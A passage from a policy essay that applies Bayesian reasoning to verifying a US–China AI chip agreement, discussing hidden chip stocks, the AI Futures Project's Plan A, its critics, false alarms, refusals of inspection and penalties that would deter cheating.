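In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

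War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt the government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. The two countries then conducted more than a thousand of them, and the complete ban that states negotiated in 1996 has still not taken effect.

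For chips, the value of four extra visits would depend on how good the leads were. In the earlier example of a satellite search, a good second test left four hidden sites among 14 suspicious buildings. Three random visits would have a 67% chance of including at least one hidden site, and seven would have a 97% chance. With a poorer second test, the four sites would be among about 300 buildings, and the chances would fall to 4% for three visits and 9% for seven. The governments would then gain more from improving the second test than from arguing about the number of visits.

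How much doubt to accept also depends on what happens without an agreement. Let B be the benefit to a state if its rival complies, and L the loss it suffers from having shown restraint if the rival cheats. The agreement is worth having when

(1 − s) × B > s × L

At a suspicion of 2.6%, the state can accept a loss of up to 38 times the benefit, and at 16%, up to about five times. The loss, L, should include only the harm the agreement adds, because without an agreement a rival could build the same secret stock and as many open data centres as it liked.

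### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an agreement that tolerates some hidden chips is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The project recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, which the project thinks would otherwise arrive in 2030.

Astral Codex Ten describes a plan in which the two governments would first order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers. Auditors from both countries would check compliance. The governments would trace existing chips through customer records and move nearly all of them to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could enter. Equipment to monitor what the chips compute would take another one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars, plus perhaps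 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario's writers expect the governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. The importance of the missing 1.5% depends on whether it is a share of China's chips or of the world's. If China holds a tenth of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% of its chips is 30,000. The group's separate estimate of what China could divert goes up to 1.4% of the world's computing power, which would be 280,000 H100-equivalents, or 14% of China's stock. In the table, the checks would probably miss a stock of 30,000 and probably find one of 280,000.

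Smuggling makes the 98.5% target hard to meet. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that roughly a third of China's computing power was smuggled in. Even if American officials could locate every chip that wasn't smuggled, they would have to find more than 95% of those that were, which they could hardly do without Beijing's help.

Plan A also sets a deadline based on the hidden chips. The group calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the governments should get what they want from the deal before then. Astral Codex Ten adds that the deal might not last much longer than that anyway, citing the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which survived for barely two years.

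The plan would make all AI research public, so a covert team could read it. In its discussion with readers, the AI Futures Project said it preferred legal progress to come from more chips rather than better algorithms. A published algorithm would speed up the covert project, but another million chips at inspected sites would not. The group also expects companies to invest less in research they must give away. One commenter reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author, had accepted that regulators would need to do most of the work of slowing algorithmic progress. If they failed, the decade could shrink considerably.

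### What the critics doubt

In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau notes that Plan A assumes that the United States and China will cooperate despite severe mistrust, that dangerous AI will continue to need a great deal of computing power, and that the monitoring equipment will work. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the scenario to "a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

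A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement made the more precise objection that the deal might leave Xi Jinping and his inner circle with less power, even as their citizens became richer. The scenario explains why the deal would be good for China, but those leaders would make the decision. Another reader replied that losing the AI race to the United States would be more dangerous for them. That is plausible if Chinese leaders believe they are losing, though they may see AI as just another important technology.

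In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman attacks the claim that such an agreement could be "trustless", meaning safe even if the other side tries its hardest to cheat, because the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Friedman adds that inspections can show whether a state has broken a rule but not why it should keep accepting the rule when its power or leadership changes.

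He is right about the word, and the Bayesian calculation shows why his objection matters in practice, because a false first declaration or a corrupted inspection team could make several checks fail together. But the agreement can still be useful if it relies on some trust, as long as it leaves each government with less doubt than it can tolerate. That looks achievable for stocks in the hundreds of thousands.

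The plan is weaker on handling disputes. In a reply to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the scenario's writers said that countries could rely on open research and a mutual threat to destroy computing power, but would have to handle other problems case by case. He thought this was still a significant improvement and invited better ideas.

### Alarms and refusals

An alarm, like silence, has to be weighed together with the earlier suspicion. With the figures used at the start, a hidden stock would trigger an alarm 90% of the time and an honest host 5%. An alarm would raise a 20% suspicion to 82%, so nearly one accusation in five would be false. If earlier silence had already cut the suspicion to 2.6%, a new, independent alarm would raise it only to 32%, and the host would probably be innocent.

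False alarms would also be hard to avoid over the life of an agreement. If two honest states each have a 5% chance per year of causing one, the chance of at least one within ten years is 64%. Governments that promised their public a perfect system would find the first false alarm very difficult to explain.

Most ambiguous findings would be small. The eight missing chips at Varn might be a clerical error, and they amount to only a tenth of the strictest threshold quantity. But if inspectors found the same gap at 200 sites, 1,600 chips would be missing. The parties should keep a running total of such gaps and check whether they have a common cause, such as one repair company that never returns faulty servers.

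Refusals are harder to interpret because honest states have secrets too. Suppose a cheat would refuse access to a suspicious building 80% of the time and an honest host 20% of the time. If the inspecting state initially put the chance of cheating at 20%, a refusal would raise it to 50%. If honest hosts refused half the time, it would rise only to 29%. Managed access makes refusals more informative because it lets an honest host agree to an inspection and still protect its secrets. Even then, a refusal shouldn't count as proof of cheating, as Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s shows.

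Daley's proposed agreement would define significant breaches and their consequences in advance. An agreement on chips should also set deadlines. A host might have a day to stop vehicles from leaving the site and a week to offer an explanation or a visit, while officials continue to talk privately. New START had a joint commission for such talks.

### What would deter cheating?

A state that expects to be caught may still cheat if nothing much would follow. Let d be the chance that its rival finds the stock in time and acts on it, G the gain from success and P the penalty. Cheating doesn't pay when

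d × P > (1 − d) × G

If the rival always acts, the table's figures imply that a penalty of less than half the gain is enough to deter a state from hiding 100,000 chips. The penalty must be 2.3 times the gain for 10,000 chips and 19 times for 1,000. If the cheat thinks there is only an even chance that its rival will act, the penalty for 10,000 chips must be almost six times the gain.

The most natural penalty is for the injured state to end its own restraint. If the agreement limits AI training, that state can start the training it had given up, and its large legal stock of compute would let it move quickly. The threat is fairly believable because carrying it out serves the injured state's own interest. It is less useful if the cheating state already has what it wanted.

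Trade is another possible source of leverage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to bring China into a mutual deal, because China will not accept permanent second place. The same restrictions could punish a breach, although China could respond with its own.

Plan A goes furthest by proposing what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Buteau describes large data centres placed or built so that their chips could be disabled or destroyed if the deal collapsed. This would stop a state from seizing the declared chips on its territory and racing ahead with them. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* treats the arrangement as a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

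It would do much less against the hidden stock, which nobody can destroy without finding it. Destroying declared chips might even help the cheating side. In the scenario, the covert project has 1/400 of the world's chips. If the two sides destroyed 90% of the legal chips, the covert project would have 1/40 as many chips as the remaining legal stock.

In the AI Futures Project's discussion, the critic who wanted to destroy the world's chip factories thought that espionage had a better than 70% chance of exposing a covert project and that exposure would very likely lead to bombing. He also expected both powers to be too afraid of AI to cheat. Another participant replied that each would still gain from slightly exceeding the agreed limit.

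Bombing is a poor response to the evidence inspectors are likely to have. If states bombed whenever an alarm had an 82% chance of being right, nearly one strike in five would hit a nuclear-armed state that had kept its promise. Smaller penalties, such as extra inspections or a temporary end to restraint, are easier to reverse if the accusation is wrong. Governments are also more likely to carry them out, which a rival would have to consider when deciding whether to hide chips.
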